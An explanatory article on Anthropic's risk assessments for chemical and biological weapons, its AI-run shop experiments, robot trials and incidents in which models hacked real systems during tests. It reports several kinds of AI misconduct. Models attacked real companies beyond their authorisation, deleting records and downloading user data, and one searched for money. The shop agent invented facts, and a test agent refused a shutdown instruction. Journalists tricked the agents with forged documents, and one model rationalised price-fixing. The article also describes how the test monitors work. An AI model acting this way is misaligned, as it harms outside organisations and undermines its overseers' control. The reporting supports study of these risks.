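Anthropic's policy now has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, says Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached this threshold, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic now applies safeguards on that assumption.

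The threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced groups trying to create weapons worse than existing ones. It used to cover a model that could "significantly help" them. It now requires a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. The August risk report concluded that Anthropic's models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding could well have meant that the models crossed the threshold.

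Anthropic made the change on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. A reasonable argument for the change is that a good general assistant speeds up most intellectual work, so "significantly help" may no longer separate dangerous models from useful ones. But thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only one route to a weapon, and that a threshold loses much of its value if a company changes it when a model comes close. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below the thresholds, because Anthropic already takes precautions for novel weapons without saying that a model has reached the threshold.

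These thresholds and the risk report's ratings are the company's judgements, while the team published the planning trials and the 2025 assessments under its own name. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, though it was substantially uncertain about the novel ones.

The report estimates the risk from novel weapons by multiplying several small probabilities. As thezvi describes it, the report gives each threat actor a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and the weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of being used or accidentally released. Together, these give a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. Ten actors would raise it to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall figures that thezvi quotes. thezvi considers several of the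 inputs too low, especially for accidental release, and points out that even 1 in 50 per decade is a serious risk when the result could be far worse than Covid-19.

The report also cites an uplift of 1.42 from a study of 2025 models, the same figure as Active Site's pooled estimate. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, published three months later, makes that number a poor guide to newer models. Anthropic's other evidence includes experts' opinions that its models have poor strategic judgement, which is less reassuring if an attacker already has a sound strategy and lacks only a particular piece of knowledge.

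*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agreed that the model probably remained below the novel-weapons threshold. The reviewers were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decisive evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability because the model had far fewer resources than the human participants.

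Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), by a group other than the Frontier Red Team, lists biological misuse of the models among the kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic introduced safeguards against such use in May 2025, but until April 2026 the biological filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

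Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that finding this gap made it more likely that similar ones existed elsewhere.

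## What happens when a model is left to run something?

The team also studies what a model does when it has to make its own decisions for weeks, rather than spending minutes or hours on an assigned task such as answering questions or attacking a test program. It made highly autonomous systems a focus for 2026. Its best-known experiment in this area is a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

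Running a shop is relevant to national security because it tests whether a model can earn money and manage resources. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI that could improve itself and earn money without people as "a striking new actor in economic and political life". Criminals could use a model that runs a business well to finance their activities. In the longer term, more capable models might have reasons of their own to gather resources without human oversight. A small shop is a cheap early test, because a model that can't run one at a profit is unlikely to be able to finance anything larger.

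### The first shop

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had built a simulation in which models run a vending machine. In early 2025, it worked with Anthropic to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The researchers named the shopkeeper Claudius.

Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

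The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. After one employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

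It did some things well, such as quickly finding suppliers of unusual goods and refusing requests for sensitive items or instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic thought better tools and prompts would fix many of the mistakes, and suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to discounts.

Anthropic had no such explanation for what happened on 31 March. Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails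 to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting that had never taken place, and resumed selling snacks.

Hardly anyone designing a test would have thought to check for this, which is a good reason to try models in real settings. But one episode in one shop isn't enough to estimate how often a model would behave this way.

### The second phase

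The shop did much better in its second phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025). Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had records of its customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. It still had to ask a human before buying anything. The researchers made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting a customer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's profit chart shows a profit every week from October 2025. By then the business had machines in New York and London too.

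Claudius also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

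Tripling refunds can lose a shop more money than cutting discounts by 80% saves, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. If a shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, the cut would save $160 and the extra refunds would cost $200. Anthropic didn't publish the equivalent figures for its own shop, but it concluded that the business might have become profitable in spite of its manager.

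It credited the compulsory checks with much of the improvement. They raised prices and lengthened delivery estimates, but made both more realistic. This makes sense, because a check brings in new information, such as what a supplier charges. The manager and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The manager's approval added little, because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

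Still, the researchers never tested the checks in isolation. They changed the models, tools, prompts and range of products in overlapping steps. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. The employees who shopped there also grew tired of pressing for discounts. To find out how much each change contributed, Anthropic would have had to run several similar shops that differed in one respect at a time.

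Employees could still talk the shop into bad or unlawful deals. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both models were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the researchers had to take back control.

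### Trials in two newsrooms

In November 2025 Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima reprinted, describes nearly 70 journalists trying to break it. One of them told the older version that it was violating a company rule and had to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, by which time it was more than $1,000 in debt.

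The newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, enforced its prices for a while. Then a reporter produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Both models accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

This happened while Anthropic's own shop was making steady profits with much the same system. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to cheat their shop, while the journalists had just started. The office profits therefore show what the shop could earn from mostly honest customers, but are little evidence of how it would do against fraud. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the model had lost track of its instructions as the conversations piled up. Logan Graham, the team's head, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models the public uses,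 and that earlier models would have done far worse.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop and cafés managed by AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, now doubts that humans could run the vending machine much better. He is hardly neutral, since his company builds these systems. He also said that the cafés and the shop were messier. People still do the physical work. The AI agent chose the shop's two workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them.

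About 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. One sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which Vendo rejected. A similar trick had worked at The Wall Street Journal, so later agents may be harder to fool, though the two trials used different systems. But Vendo received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control to a human. That refusal is sensible if the journalist counted as an ordinary customer, but it would be alarming if the instruction had come from someone with the authority to give it.

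An AI shopkeeper that resists its customers may still break the law on its own initiative. Anthropic reports that in a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after earlier calling it unethical.

### Project Fetch

People did all the physical work for Claudius. In August 2025 the team tested whether a model could help people control a robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two groups of four and gave each group a four-legged robot. Only one group could use Claude. Over a day, each group had to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the group had written, and finally without human steering.

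The group with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the group without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the group with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and reading its sensors. The group without Claude gave up on the easiest way to connect after reading incorrect claims online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. The difference in time would probably have been larger without that hint. The group without Claude was faster at some things, including writing the program that steered the robot, though the program from the group with Claude was easier to use. Neither group got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

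The experiment compared two teams of four, so one unusually able or unlucky person could have changed the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it said this felt strange. Anthropic acknowledged that the gap between the teams would probably be narrower among people less used to AI.

In a follow-up reported in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt most of the same tasks with little human help. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Across three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human groups had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the group with Claude and 361 for the group without. Opus 4.1, which had helped the first group, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting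 to the robot. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics in between.

Three trials are enough to establish a difference this large, and the model's times varied little. But Opus 4.7 couldn't fetch the ball either. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed the ball with too little control. People steering by hand had learned to control the ball by watching where it went and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too, given more time and better tools.

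### Break-ins during hacking tests

In these experiments, the researchers chose how much freedom to give the model. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, the models had more freedom than Anthropic knew. They were doing capture-the-flag challenges built by the security firm Irregular, and their prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The models used that connection to gain unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

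Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It stopped its cyber tests the same day and had found the first three incidents by the next. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That fraction doesn't measure how often a model would attack real systems if it had the chance, because many of the other runs presumably had no open connection.

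This review missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the wider search that followed, a first scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged.

In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four separate runs, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. In another incident, Mythos 5 affected 15 real systems and gained access to a security company's database. It also tried and failed to find money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number. This was a small example of the unsupervised search for resources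 that the team had worried about when it set up the shop. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their makers intend. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three had stopped.

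By September Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. Researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. The research model usually carried on with its attack, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that this was unauthorised. Anthropic now thinks the models went wrong because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

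Restarting a model many times also shows roughly how often it misbehaves, which a single incident can't. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on the real internet could be quite different.

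Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made. A monitor now watches its internal tests and, if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must confirm beforehand that the environment is sealed and that the challenge has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Prompts must also tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, since that instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, as it did here. Anthropic had resumed its tests under these rules by the end of August.

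On the day of the July report, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the disclosures "something of a pattern", coming so soon after OpenAI's (Willison, 2026). In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, saw a failure of containment and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that a sealed environment would have prevented these incidents. But a model can't be sealed off when its job requires the internet, as running a shop does. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

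METR, the independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic has promised METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with the group. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings as of early December.
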